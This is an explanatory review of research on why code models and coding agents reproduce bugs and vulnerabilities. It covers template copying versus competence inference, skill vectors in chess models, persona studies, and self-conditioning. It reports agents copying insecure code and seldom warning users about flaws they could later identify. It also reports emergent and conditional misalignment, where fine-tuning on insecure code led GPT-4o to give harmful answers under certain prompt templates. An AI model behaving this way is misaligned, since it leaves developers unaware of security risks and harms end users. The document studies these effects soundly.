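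### Coding agents among other applications

A coding agent chooses which files to read, so insecure code matters only if the agent finds and uses it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with current agents in two settings. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name).

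In the more controlled setting, the agent had to write a new backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. There were 24 applications, each written in four languages, for 96 tasks in total. One application, TemplateForge, lets users store text templates and import them from files on the server. If the program opens any path a user sends, an attacker can read private files.

The project could also contain up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders, which the new application did not need and the prompt did not mention. Sun and colleagues made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application by adding or removing security patches, then checked that both versions still worked. They ran every task with secure neighbouring applications, with insecure ones and with none.

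Their measure, pass-sec, is the share of runs in which the program works and the security tests find no vulnerability. In symbols, it is

$$\text{pass-sec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(w_i \prod_{v} s_{i,v}\Big).$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *w* is 1 if the program from run *i* works and 0 otherwise. For each type of vulnerability *v* that could occur in the task, *s* is 1 if the tests don't find it in that program and 0 if they do. A run therefore adds 1 to the sum only if its program works and the tests find no vulnerabilities in it.

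If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 of those also resist all the attacks, pass-sec is 60%. Broken programs and insecure ones both count as failures, so a lower score can result from more broken programs, more insecure ones, or both.

The table shows how the neighbours changed pass-sec compared with having none. The differences are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with percent signs. A few entries are calculated from other figures in the paper.

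| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The average loss from insecure neighbours is small, at 3.4 points, or about ten of the 288 runs each agent did per condition (three per task). If roughly half of all runs succeed, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points for one agent, or 2.4 points for the three combined. The true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because all conditions use the same tasks. All three agents did worse with insecure neighbours, but this harm is less certain than the 7.8-point gap between insecure and secure neighbours.

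With an added instruction to match the style of the existing applications, going from one neighbour to five increased both the loss from insecure neighbours and the gain from secure ones. This makes the results less likely to be noise.

### Missing code in real C and C++ projects

The other setting used real projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. Sun and colleagues started from known memory vulnerabilities, where a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it. They deleted the lines around each vulnerability and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description that did not mention the security problem. Each task had two versions, which differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was.

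One of the 20 pairs comes from OpenSC. The missing code has to add two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed amount of memory. Another file does the same job for a different type of card. Slightly simplified, its secure version contains:

```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2) {
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
}
p->value[p->len++] = (u8) (file->id / 256);
```

The `if` statement stops the function when there is no room for two more bytes. The insecure version leaves it out.

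In the two runs that Sun and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project, found this file and reused its code. With the secure version of the file, it wrote that it was "applying that block verbatim", and its program included the check. With the insecure version, it copied the code without the check, and its program crashed on the test input. This is a very literal case of template copying, and it happened even though the agent could have added the check itself.

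Sun and colleagues gave these tasks to five models, adding Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the original three. Pass-sec was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. With 100 runs per model in each condition, gaps this large are not plausibly due to chance.

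It's also implausible that the insecure code elsewhere caused the gap by blocking a secure solution, because Sun and colleagues confirmed that the official fix prevented the crash in both versions of the project. Memory of the original project can't easily explain the gap, since the missing code was the same in both versions, but it may have affected the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs but failed because it had no network access. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its reasoning records.

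The 35.4 points apply to tasks where similar code exists elsewhere, and most programming tasks probably don't have such a close example to copy. Sun and colleagues began with 1,507 vulnerabilities and kept only those that had similar code elsewhere and whose fix changed a single function. That left 253, of which they reviewed about 50 by hand and used 20. In each pair, one version kept the project's original code, which could mix secure and insecure examples. For the other version, they rewrote the similar code to be all secure or all insecure, which may be more uniform than a real project.

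The security test used only one input, known to trigger the original vulnerability, so it could miss other flaws. A program counted as working if it compiled, even if it did the wrong thing.

### How much of the gap is harm

Sun and colleagues explain that they could not define a neutral version of the C and C++ tasks, without similar code, because these tasks depend on the surrounding project. The gap between results with secure and insecure code therefore combines the benefit of secure code and the harm of insecure code, like the gap between correct and faulty examples in the 2021 Codex experiment.

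The other experiments don't provide a reliable way to divide the 35.4 points between help from secure neighbouring code and harm from insecure code, because their own splits differ. Help accounted for 9.0 of the 12.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol in the backend tasks, while harm accounted for 70 of the 94 points in the Copilot test.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger in the C and C++ tasks because the agents had to read the surrounding code, whereas reading the neighbouring applications was optional. This is probably part of the reason, but the similar code in OpenSC was also nearly a complete answer to the task, while a neighbouring application shared only some features with the new one. The experiment changed both the need to read the code and its similarity to the task, so it can't show how much each contributed to the larger gap.

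### Instructions to follow the style or to take care

Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with extra instructions in the prompt. One was to explore the existing code and follow its structure and style. Another was to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it. They separately tested a third, which was to follow good security practice and didn't mention existing code.

When told to follow the existing style, agents copied more of both the good and the bad in the surrounding code. In the backend tasks, this instruction doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. Developers often have good reasons to ask for consistent style, and the instruction contains nothing about security. But an agent that copies a whole block of code to match the style will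 also leave out any checks that the block lacks.

In the backend tasks, the warning about bugs removed Claude Opus 5's loss from insecure neighbours and reduced GLM 5.3's, compared with no instruction, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also benefited less from secure neighbours when warned about bugs than when told to follow the neighbours' style. Sun and colleagues think that caution makes agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than only on the insecure parts.

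In the C and C++ tasks, both the warning and the general security reminder narrowed the gap for every model, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% when the similar code was secure, which shows that it could solve these tasks securely, but only 68% when the similar code was insecure.

These agents responded to instructions more than the 2021 Codex models did, as one would expect after training to follow requests. The security reminder also greatly improved the backend programs that agents wrote with no neighbouring code. The reminder is therefore useful whether or not the existing code is insecure, but it doesn't replace fixing insecure code.

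### Vulnerabilities that do not fit the new task

If competence inference is the main cause, the type of vulnerability shouldn't matter much, because a programmer who stores passwords without protection may also forget to check file paths. If template copying is the main cause, code that stores passwords badly should lead to more badly stored passwords but do little harm to an application that has no passwords.

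Sun and colleagues also tested neighbouring applications whose types of vulnerability could not occur in the new one. They told the agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had produced larger effects in the earlier tests. Whether these neighbours were secure or insecure, pass-sec changed only slightly, rising for some agents and falling for others. By contrast, insecure neighbours with relevant vulnerabilities had lowered the score for every agent under the same instruction.

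They also introduced just one type of vulnerability at a time into the neighbouring code. Vulnerabilities of that type then became more common in the new code. The increase was especially large for poorly protected passwords, unchecked file paths and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers. When the neighbouring code contained a different type of vulnerability from the one being tested, the changes were again small and inconsistent. This is the cleaner comparison, because the neighbouring code still contained a secure version of the feature being tested.

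Together, these results are better explained by the model copying a template than by it making a general judgement of the author's skill. They also count against the unfamiliar-input explanation, since an irrelevant vulnerability should be about as unfamiliar to the model as a relevant one.

Competence inference could still have a small effect. Even relevant vulnerabilities changed pass-sec by only a few points in most of the backend tests, so a general effect of one or two points would be hard to detect. The insecure neighbours also may not have looked like the work of a poor programmer, because they were fairly good code apart from their vulnerabilities. Other language models had written them, Sun and colleagues had repaired their functional errors, and every one passed its functional tests.

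A narrower inference would also produce the same results. From several applications that never check file paths, an agent might conclude that this project's developers don't know about the problem, or that they consider it unimportant because the service runs on a private network. It would then leave out the check without inferring that the developers are careless in general. Tests that vary the type of vulnerability can't distinguish this inference from copying, because both would lead to more vulnerabilities of the same type.

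### What agents wrote when asked about their code

Sun and colleagues questioned GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about vulnerable programs the models had written in the C and C++ tasks. In separate continuations of the same session, they asked the agent whether its code contained any bugs or why it had written the code that way. They classified the answers by hand.

| Answer (% of vulnerable programs) | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
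|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerability | 75.8 | 69.7 | 64.2 | 69.9 |
| Cited similarly vulnerable code as a model | 78.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |

The explanations fit template copying, but they are weak evidence for it. An agent writes its explanation after the code is finished, using a session record that shows which files it opened. A different model, or a person, could read the same record and give the same explanation without knowing what determined the code. Asking an agent to explain its code also prompts it to justify the code, and consistency with the rest of the project is an obvious justification.

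Sun and colleagues asked for explanations only when the agent had written vulnerable code in the insecure version of a project, so there is no comparison with the secure projects. If agents cited similar code just as often after ignoring it, the 76.5% would be very weak evidence about the cause. The experiment that changed only the similar code is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own behaviour.

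The answers about bugs are more informative. An agent counted as successful only if it identified the specific vulnerability. The result is good evidence that these agents could usually find the problem when asked to look, but it doesn't show that they had noticed it while writing. A question about bugs gives the agent a different task, and people also find mistakes on a second reading of their own work that they missed on the first.

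The newer agents could usually find the vulnerability they had copied, and they wrote secure code much more often when the example was secure. Chen and colleagues had no such evidence when they argued that Codex was misaligned, so by their definition, the case for calling the behaviour misaligned is stronger for these agents, whatever process produces it. Sun and colleagues describe a misalignment between what agents know about security and what they do.

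Agents rarely mentioned the vulnerability without being asked. The final message included a warning in 11.8% of vulnerable runs for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% for Claude Opus 5, and 0% for the other three models. A developer who reads only that message would usually have no reason to suspect a problem.

Sun and colleagues warn that each copied vulnerability can serve as an example for later work, though their experiments cover only one step. They suggest adding a review stage after an agent finishes writing. The agents' answers about bugs make this idea promising, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether agents would fix the bugs they found, or how often they would report vulnerabilities in secure code.

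## Do models judge how skilled the author is?

According to the competence inference hypothesis, faulty code in the context lowers the model's internal estimate of the author's skill, and this lower estimate makes the model write worse code in general, even where the original faults could not recur. A repeat of the off-by-one loop from `sum_to` would therefore be weak evidence for the hypothesis. Stronger evidence would be a next function that has no loop, where the model's code failed to handle an empty string.

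Andreas splits his argument about authors in the same way. He claims that language models sometimes infer properties of whoever wrote the context, and that these properties then influence the text the models generate. A model could do the first without the second. For example, it might represent that `sum_to` is wrong and still write the next function as well as it can.

### What an ideal predictor would do

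Suppose that careful programmers wrote 70% of the files in a training corpus and careless ones wrote the other 30%. Careful programmers get 10% of their functions wrong, and careless ones get 50% wrong (these figures are all invented). Each file has one author, and for a given type of author, an error in one function doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

If *w* is the probability that the author of a file is careless, the probability that the next function is wrong is

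$$0.1(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.1 + 0.4w.$$

Before seeing any code, a predictor that knows these figures sets *w* to 0.3, which gives 22%. After three wrong functions, Bayes' rule gives

$$w = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5^3}{0.3 \times 0.5^3 + 0.7 \times 0.1^3} = \frac{0.0375}{0.0382} \approx 0.98.$$

The predictor now assigns a probability close to 1 to the author being careless, so it gives the next function a nearly 50% chance of being wrong. The same calculation works for other files.

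| Functions already in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Probability that the next function is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Three correct | 7% | 13% |
| Two correct, one wrong | 40% | 26% |
| One wrong | 68% | 37% |
| Three wrong | 98% | 49% |

The error rate more than doubles when all three functions in the prompt are wrong, but barely rises when only one is. If real models worked like this, the 2021 Codex experiment would overstate the harm bugs do in an ordinary file, because the functions in each of its prompts were either all wrong or all correct.

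The calculation proves that the best possible predictor for this corpus would write more bugs after a prompt that contains bugs, and that a predictor that ignored the author's skill would be less accurate. It doesn't prove that real models do anything similar. Training may not find this solution, and later training to follow instructions has a different objective. Copying from the prompt could also produce a rise from 22% to 49% without any estimate of the author's skill.

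The example also assumes that programmers who are careless with one kind of code are careless with other kinds. If programmers who are careless with loops were no more likely than others to be careless with databases, three wrong loops would raise the error rate for the next loop to 49% but leave the rate for database queries at 22%. A good predictor trained on such a corpus would behave much like the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested, which were hardly affected by vulnerabilities that could not occur in the new application.

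However bad the context looks, the predictor also never predicts a higher error rate than that of the worst authors in its corpus, which is 50% here. In the 2021 Copilot test, one vulnerable database function led to vulnerable code in 94% of suggestions. Inferring that the author is generally careless could explain this only if careless programmers almost always wrote vulnerable queries. Some beginners may do so because they never learned the safe form, but then the model has inferred a specific habit, which is hard to distinguish from copying the example.

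### Learning to recognise authors

Andreas tested whether a network can learn to distinguish authors without labels. He invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of statements, A, another believes a different set, B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including any contradictions. A single author writes each article, and the text doesn't state the author's type.

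Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could predict the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to its average for articles by A-type authors, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network learned to represent the author, and this representation affected what it wrote. However, he designed the corpus so that the author's type was almost the only thing to learn, and real code has far more to predict.

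Chess is a more realistic test, because the Elo rating gives a numerical measure of players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games played by people on the website Lichess. Each game was a string of moves such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, without the players' ratings, and the models learned only to predict the next character.

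Karvonen then trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the numbers inside a network (its activations). The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger chess model and 69.3% of the time for a network of the same size with random weights. The random network is a needed baseline because the moves themselves contain signs of skill, which a probe can partly pick up even from an untrained network.

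A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. This gave a "skill vector" *v*, which he could add to the model's activations *x* or subtract from them while it played:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The number α sets the size of the change. The table gives the larger model's win rate in percent, counting a draw as half a win, against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level (rated about 1300).

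| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The games with random moves closely parallel buggy context, because someone who saw only those moves would think the players were terrible. The model won far fewer of these games than usual, but adding the skill vector raised its win rate by a factor of 2.6, so it could play better from those positions than it did without the vector. Karvonen suggests that the model had been continuing the game as if the players were unskilled. When he ran the probe on 4,000 games that started this way, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill.

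The drop in performance after subtracting the vector is weak evidence by itself, because many disturbances to a network would make it play worse. Adding the vector improved play, which is much harder to produce by accident. It helped a lot only after the random moves and added just 2.7 points from the standard position, as expected if the vector mainly corrects a low estimate of skill instead of making the model better at chess in general.

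The probe's 99.4% is less impressive than it looks because the probe could output only "low" or "high" and was trained on ordinary human games. Random moves also lead to unfamiliar positions, some of which may already be lost. The skill vector recovered 26.5 points of the 52.9-point gap between the two starting positions, so about half of the loss could have other causes. Karvonen also tried several settings for the intervention and reports the best results.

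Still, this is good evidence that models infer a player's skill in chess. They inferred it from the moves, without a label, and the inferred skill affected new moves that they could hardly have copied from the random ones. This kind of inference may work less well in programming, because a chess rating helps to predict nearly every move a player makes, while a programmer may be excellent at algorithms and know nothing about security.

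### Wrong answers about unrelated subjects

TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas describes a test in which TruthfulQA's creators put other questions and answers in the prompt before the question to be answered. With ordinary examples, about 38% of the model's answers were true. This rose to 58% when the examples gave true answers attributed to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when they contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

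The examples were about other subjects, so the model couldn't find the answers in them. The Professor Smith prompt partly stated the author's reliability, but with the conspiracy theories the model had to infer it from the false claims, just as it would have to infer carelessness from faulty functions. However, several conspiracy theories in a row also establish a type of text in which another surprising claim is the natural next answer. A subtle bug in an ordinary Python file gives a much weaker signal of this kind.

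Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable writers share features such as a formal style, and that a model learns to treat them as a group, which they call a persona. In experiments on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, a probe using the model's activations after the question but before the answer could partly predict whether the answer would be true. Its F1 score was about 0.65 out of 1, which was better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues think the signal probably came from the question's style or from false assumptions in it. The model may have inferred an unreliable speaker from the wording, but there were no earlier errors it could have used.

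They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge, even though learning that blood type doesn't influence personality, for example, shouldn't help a model explain that one day's weather isn't the climate. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Training on two ordinary question-answering datasets didn't raise it, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement.

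Part of the gain may come from a habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a different set of misconceptions, the share of answers that human judges rated true rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. The harm from training on false answers carried over more clearly, lowering the share to 31%.

Most of these results come from changing the model's weights, which faulty code in a prompt doesn't do. Joshi and colleagues also tried putting true answers in the prompt without further training. Twenty examples made the model substantially more truthful, but ten did not. This result is closer to the improvement in Codex when its prompt contained correct functions, although it doesn't show what false examples would have done.

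### Why mistakes have to go together

Joshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented arithmetic, which shows when general inference is possible. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. A symbol at the start of each equation named the agent who had supposedly written it. They trained small networks on these equations, then tested their predictions of how an agent would use an operator they had never seen that agent use.

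In one version of the training data, some agents were reliable with every operator and others with none. The network extended an agent's reliability to the new operator. In the other version, each agent in the main group was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap. The network did not generalise in a clear pattern, and even gave false answers for the most truthful of the new agents.

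Likewise, in the example above, inferring how careful a programmer is in general helps a predictor only if different kinds of mistakes tend to come from the same people. On GitHub, this is probably true for some kinds of mistakes but not others. A wrong variable name and an off-by-one loop may both come from haste, while a weak encryption method may come from an old tutorial that the programmer followed carefully.

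In this experiment, the agent's symbol identified the author, so the network didn't have to infer reliability from errors in the current text. The symbol worked much like a quality label, which Chen and colleagues had suggested adding to code as a remedy for Codex's behaviour. Andreas argues that information about authors might help even if only a small number of training documents included it. He points to earlier models that were easier to control because they were trained with authors' identities.

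Labels could also help show whether a model is inferring the author's skill or copying its context. In the programmer example, a reliable "careful" label sets *w* to 0, so the expected error rate is 10% even after three wrong functions. The label should not help a model that only copies its context. Researchers could train a model on labelled code, plant faulty functions under the "careful" label and check whether the error rate in the new code returns to a low level.

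The arithmetic experiment supports one assumption behind this test, that a model can learn quality separately from content. The agent determined whether the answer was likely to be true, and the operator and numbers determined what the true and false answers were. But each training example contained only one equation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would outweigh wrong equations that came just before the new one.

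### Author names in Copilot prompts

Some Python files contain a line that names the author. Pearce and colleagues added such a line to the SQL injection task in their Copilot test to see whether it mattered. One version named Andrey Petrov, the lead author of the popular library `urllib3`. They expected his name to help because so many people use his code that somebody has probably checked it for security errors. Another version named Hammond Pearce, the lead author of their paper.

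The table compares the two names with some other changes that left the existing code's behaviour the same.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author named as Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 |
| Author named as Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Note added about a fixed SQL injection vulnerability | 12 of 25 |
| Comment describing the task removed | 13 of 25 |

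The model seems to have written safer code under Petrov's name and less safe code under Pearce's, but the evidence is very weak. A fall from six vulnerable suggestions to four could easily be chance. Twelve of the sixteen changes that Pearce and colleagues tried increased the number of vulnerable suggestions, including a change from spaces to tabs, so the unchanged prompt may have produced unusually few by chance. Several changes that have nothing to do with skill had at least as large an effect as Pearce's name.

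Even a clear effect would have shown only that Copilot responded to a name, not that it can infer skill from mistakes.

The version with misspelled names and comments comes closer to that. Bad spelling doesn't make a query vulnerable, but it may suggest a careless author. The misspellings more than doubled the share of vulnerable suggestions, which is the kind of result competence inference predicts. However, removing the comment had almost as large an effect, so the misspellings may have raised the share by making the comment less useful. They also made the prompt less like the training data. A better test would use many tasks and several kinds of harmless sloppiness, with equally unusual but tidy code as a control.

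### A feature for errors in code

To infer how competent the author is, a model must also register that the earlier code is wrong. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a part of a model's activity that seems to do this. They studied Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model already trained beyond next-token prediction. They used a second network to break its internal activity into millions of "features", each ideally corresponding to a single concept.

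One feature became active at the misspelled variable in this function:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

The feature also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. It activated on division by zero, text passed to a function that needs a number, and writing to an invalid memory address as well. The feature therefore covers a broad range of programming errors, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that other features probably represent other kinds.

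The researchers then changed the feature's strength. When they set it to three times its normal maximum after a correct version of `add`, the model produced an error message with the false explanation that Python cannot add two integers. When they set it to a large negative value after the faulty version, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the typo. In one variation, where the prompt ended with the symbol for a new line of input, the model rewrote the whole function without the bug, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

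These changes show that the error-recognition feature influences what the model writes, but not that the model infers the author is less skilled. An error message is the right continuation after a misspelled variable even if an expert made the typo. To test whether the model makes this inference, researchers would have to strengthen the feature while the model writes an unrelated function, then count the bugs in that function.

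The feature also responds mostly to errors that make a program crash or obviously misbehave. The bugs in the Codex experiment were often subtler, like the wrong but valid variable in `anti_shuffle`. A model that can detect a missing variable may not be able to detect that kind of mistake.

### Late layers that copy wrong answers

The evidence from inside models is stronger for copying. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 examples of text classification, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, in a toy task with objects and categories, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all be labelled "sport".

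The models then had to classify a new item. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had used for that class. For "beet", it would tend to answer "sport" rather than another wrong label such as "animal". After 40 examples, it chose the examples' wrong label about twice as often as at the start. A model that was merely confused would choose among the wrong labels at random.

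A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Halawi and colleagues converted each layer's intermediate results into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. In GPT-J, a gap appeared at about the fourteenth layer, and accuracy with incorrect examples then fell.

Skipping the layers after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the labels in the prompt were wrong, and lowered it only from 65.5% to 64.0% when they were correct. The benefit was much smaller for two other models, at 2.7 percentage points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 for each score. The pattern of later layers overwriting a right answer is therefore clear in GPT-J but less clear in the other two models.

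Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current prediction. Some heads in the later layers attended to earlier examples of the same class and raised the probability of those examples' labels. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, shrank the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

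This is direct evidence of template copying, because the researchers identified components that copy and showed that removing them reduced the errors. About three fifths of the gap remained. Other copying heads may explain the rest, or a different process may, such as a general judgement that the source is unreliable. When Halawi and colleagues assigned labels at random, so that there was no consistent error to copy, GPT-J still scored 15 points lower than it did after correct labels. It scored 28 points lower when the labels were consistently wrong. But copying can explain some of the 15-point loss too, because a head that copies from similar examples will also copy random mistakes.

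The task was also much simpler than programming. The model only had to choose from a few labels, and the examples often contained the exact wrong word it could give as an answer. Halawi and colleagues suggest a parallel with a beginner who keeps using the wrong method name. Their result fits that case well but is less relevant to a prompt in which three unrelated bugs come before a fourth task.

The chess and arithmetic studies suggest that a model could be judging the author's skill even if its early layers contain the correct answer, because the estimate of skill need not affect the whole calculation. Karvonen's probe for skill worked best at the final layer, and he suggests that the chess model works out possible moves and the players' skill in parallel, then combines the two near the end. Joshi and colleagues found that their arithmetic network represented both the true and the false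 answer, whichever agent came first. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, compared with under 50% and about 25% for the answer to an unrelated operation. A model may therefore work out the right answer and still give the wrong one, whether it is copying an example or matching the author.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

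If a model draws broad conclusions from bad code, the effects might extend beyond code. Studies of emergent misalignment have found something like this after fine-tuning. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also gave harmful answers, such as dangerous medical advice, to questions unrelated to programming.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined how the effect depends on the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversations. Without special instructions, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of their general questions. When the instructions asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the template was 31.2%.

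The template contained no insecure code, and the questions were not about programming. A prompt that looked like the training examples was enough to bring out a much broader change in behaviour. This supports one assumption of competence inference, that a model can connect bad code with a general trait of the code's author and display that trait in some contexts but not others.

Someone who quietly gives a user insecure code could be incompetent or malicious, but the harmful answers fit malice much better, so the trait isn't lack of skill. Dubiński and colleagues also discuss a version of the training data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The original study of emergent misalignment found no broad change after that training, although the code was still insecure, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. In the new tests, however, GPT-4.1 did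 give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled this training data, so the innocent explanation reduced the effect but didn't remove it completely.

All these effects came after fine-tuning, which changes the model permanently. They don't show whether a few insecure functions in the prompt would change how an ordinary model behaves outside programming. One could test this by giving a model either secure or insecure versions of the same functions and then asking it general questions about money, medicine or personal plans. Different answers would suggest that the model had inferred something about the author well beyond coding habits. If the answers stayed the same, the model could still have inferred that the author programs badly, since a bad programmer may give good medical advice.

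### How far this is confirmed for code

It is plausible, but unconfirmed, that base code models infer how skilled a programmer is. The chess models show that next-token training can produce an estimate of skill that affects later output, and Codex was trained in the same general way on files by good and bad programmers. A similar estimate may have contributed to the 2021 result, but the direct evidence of copying is stronger.

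A large general effect looks unlikely in current coding agents, because irrelevant vulnerabilities mattered little in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Training may be part of the reason. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on true answers replaces whatever persona it infers with the truthful one. Training on good code could likewise teach an agent to write like a careful programmer, regardless of who wrote the existing files. Such training wouldn't stop the agent from copying existing code, because users often want that.

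The kinds of new bugs would provide some evidence, since a model that writes like a weak programmer should make a weak programmer's mistakes. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to add bugs to Java programs and compared them with a published list of common student errors. When the prompt left out the list, 68.8% of the bugs were of types not on it, compared with 6.4% when the prompt included it. This is weak evidence of what GPT-4 would infer from faulty code, because the researchers asked for bugs and the shorter prompt gave no information about student errors. Many of the unlisted bugs were also logic and off-by-one errors, which students do make. Mistakes in published code would be a better comparison because, before anyone else sees a program, students fix most of the errors that stop it from running.

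Karvonen's method offers a more direct test. Researchers could collect correct and faulty solutions to many programming tasks and subtract the average activations for the faulty solutions from those for the correct ones to get a vector for code quality. They could then add this vector to the model's activations while it writes a new function after faulty examples. The new functions should give the model no chance to repeat the planted bugs. If the vector restored most of the lost pass@1 but had little effect after correct examples, that would be strong evidence that the model had been matching the author's apparent skill.

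## When the earlier mistakes are the model's own

If a coding agent wrote the faulty `sum_to` earlier in its work, the file contains the same tokens as if a person had written the function. In a conversation, markers show which answers came from the model, but those answers still influence the next token like any other text.

A model can become more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its context, an effect called *self-conditioning*. This adds a possible feedback loop, because each new error also enters the context and can make another more likely.

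### Errors that add up and errors that cause more errors

Long tasks often go wrong without any feedback loop. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the chance of a perfect run over 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The model would make at least one mistake in 63% of such tasks, but it would be as reliable at step 100 as at step 1.

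With self-conditioning, the error rate itself rises. In a simple version, the chance of an error at the next step is a base rate a plus b times the share of earlier steps that were wrong. The rate e stops rising once it equals that share:

$$e = a + be, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

If a is 1%, the long-run error rate is 2% for b = 0.5 and 10% for b = 0.9. With strong feedback, the rate approaches its limit very slowly. After 100 steps, the expected error rate would be about 1.9% for b = 0.5 but only 4.7% for b = 0.9. All these numbers are illustrative.

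In this model, self-conditioning does not change the chance of a perfect run, which stays at 37% because it starts only after the first error. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after an error, because a program with one bug is usually easier to repair than one with ten.

An error rate can rise without self-conditioning, because later steps may be harder and models often do worse with a long context even if everything in it is correct. To test for self-conditioning, an experiment has to vary the errors in the context and hold the rest fixed.

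### The running-sum experiment

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with arithmetic instead of code. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. In the paper's example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) give 57, and adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings the total to −39.

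The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so nearly all errors come from carrying out simple steps. In the main experiments, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

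The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any drop from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history was due to context length, and any further drop as they added errors was due to the errors.

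Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, and that it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because they set the error rate themselves, neither harder tasks nor longer context can explain the further drop.

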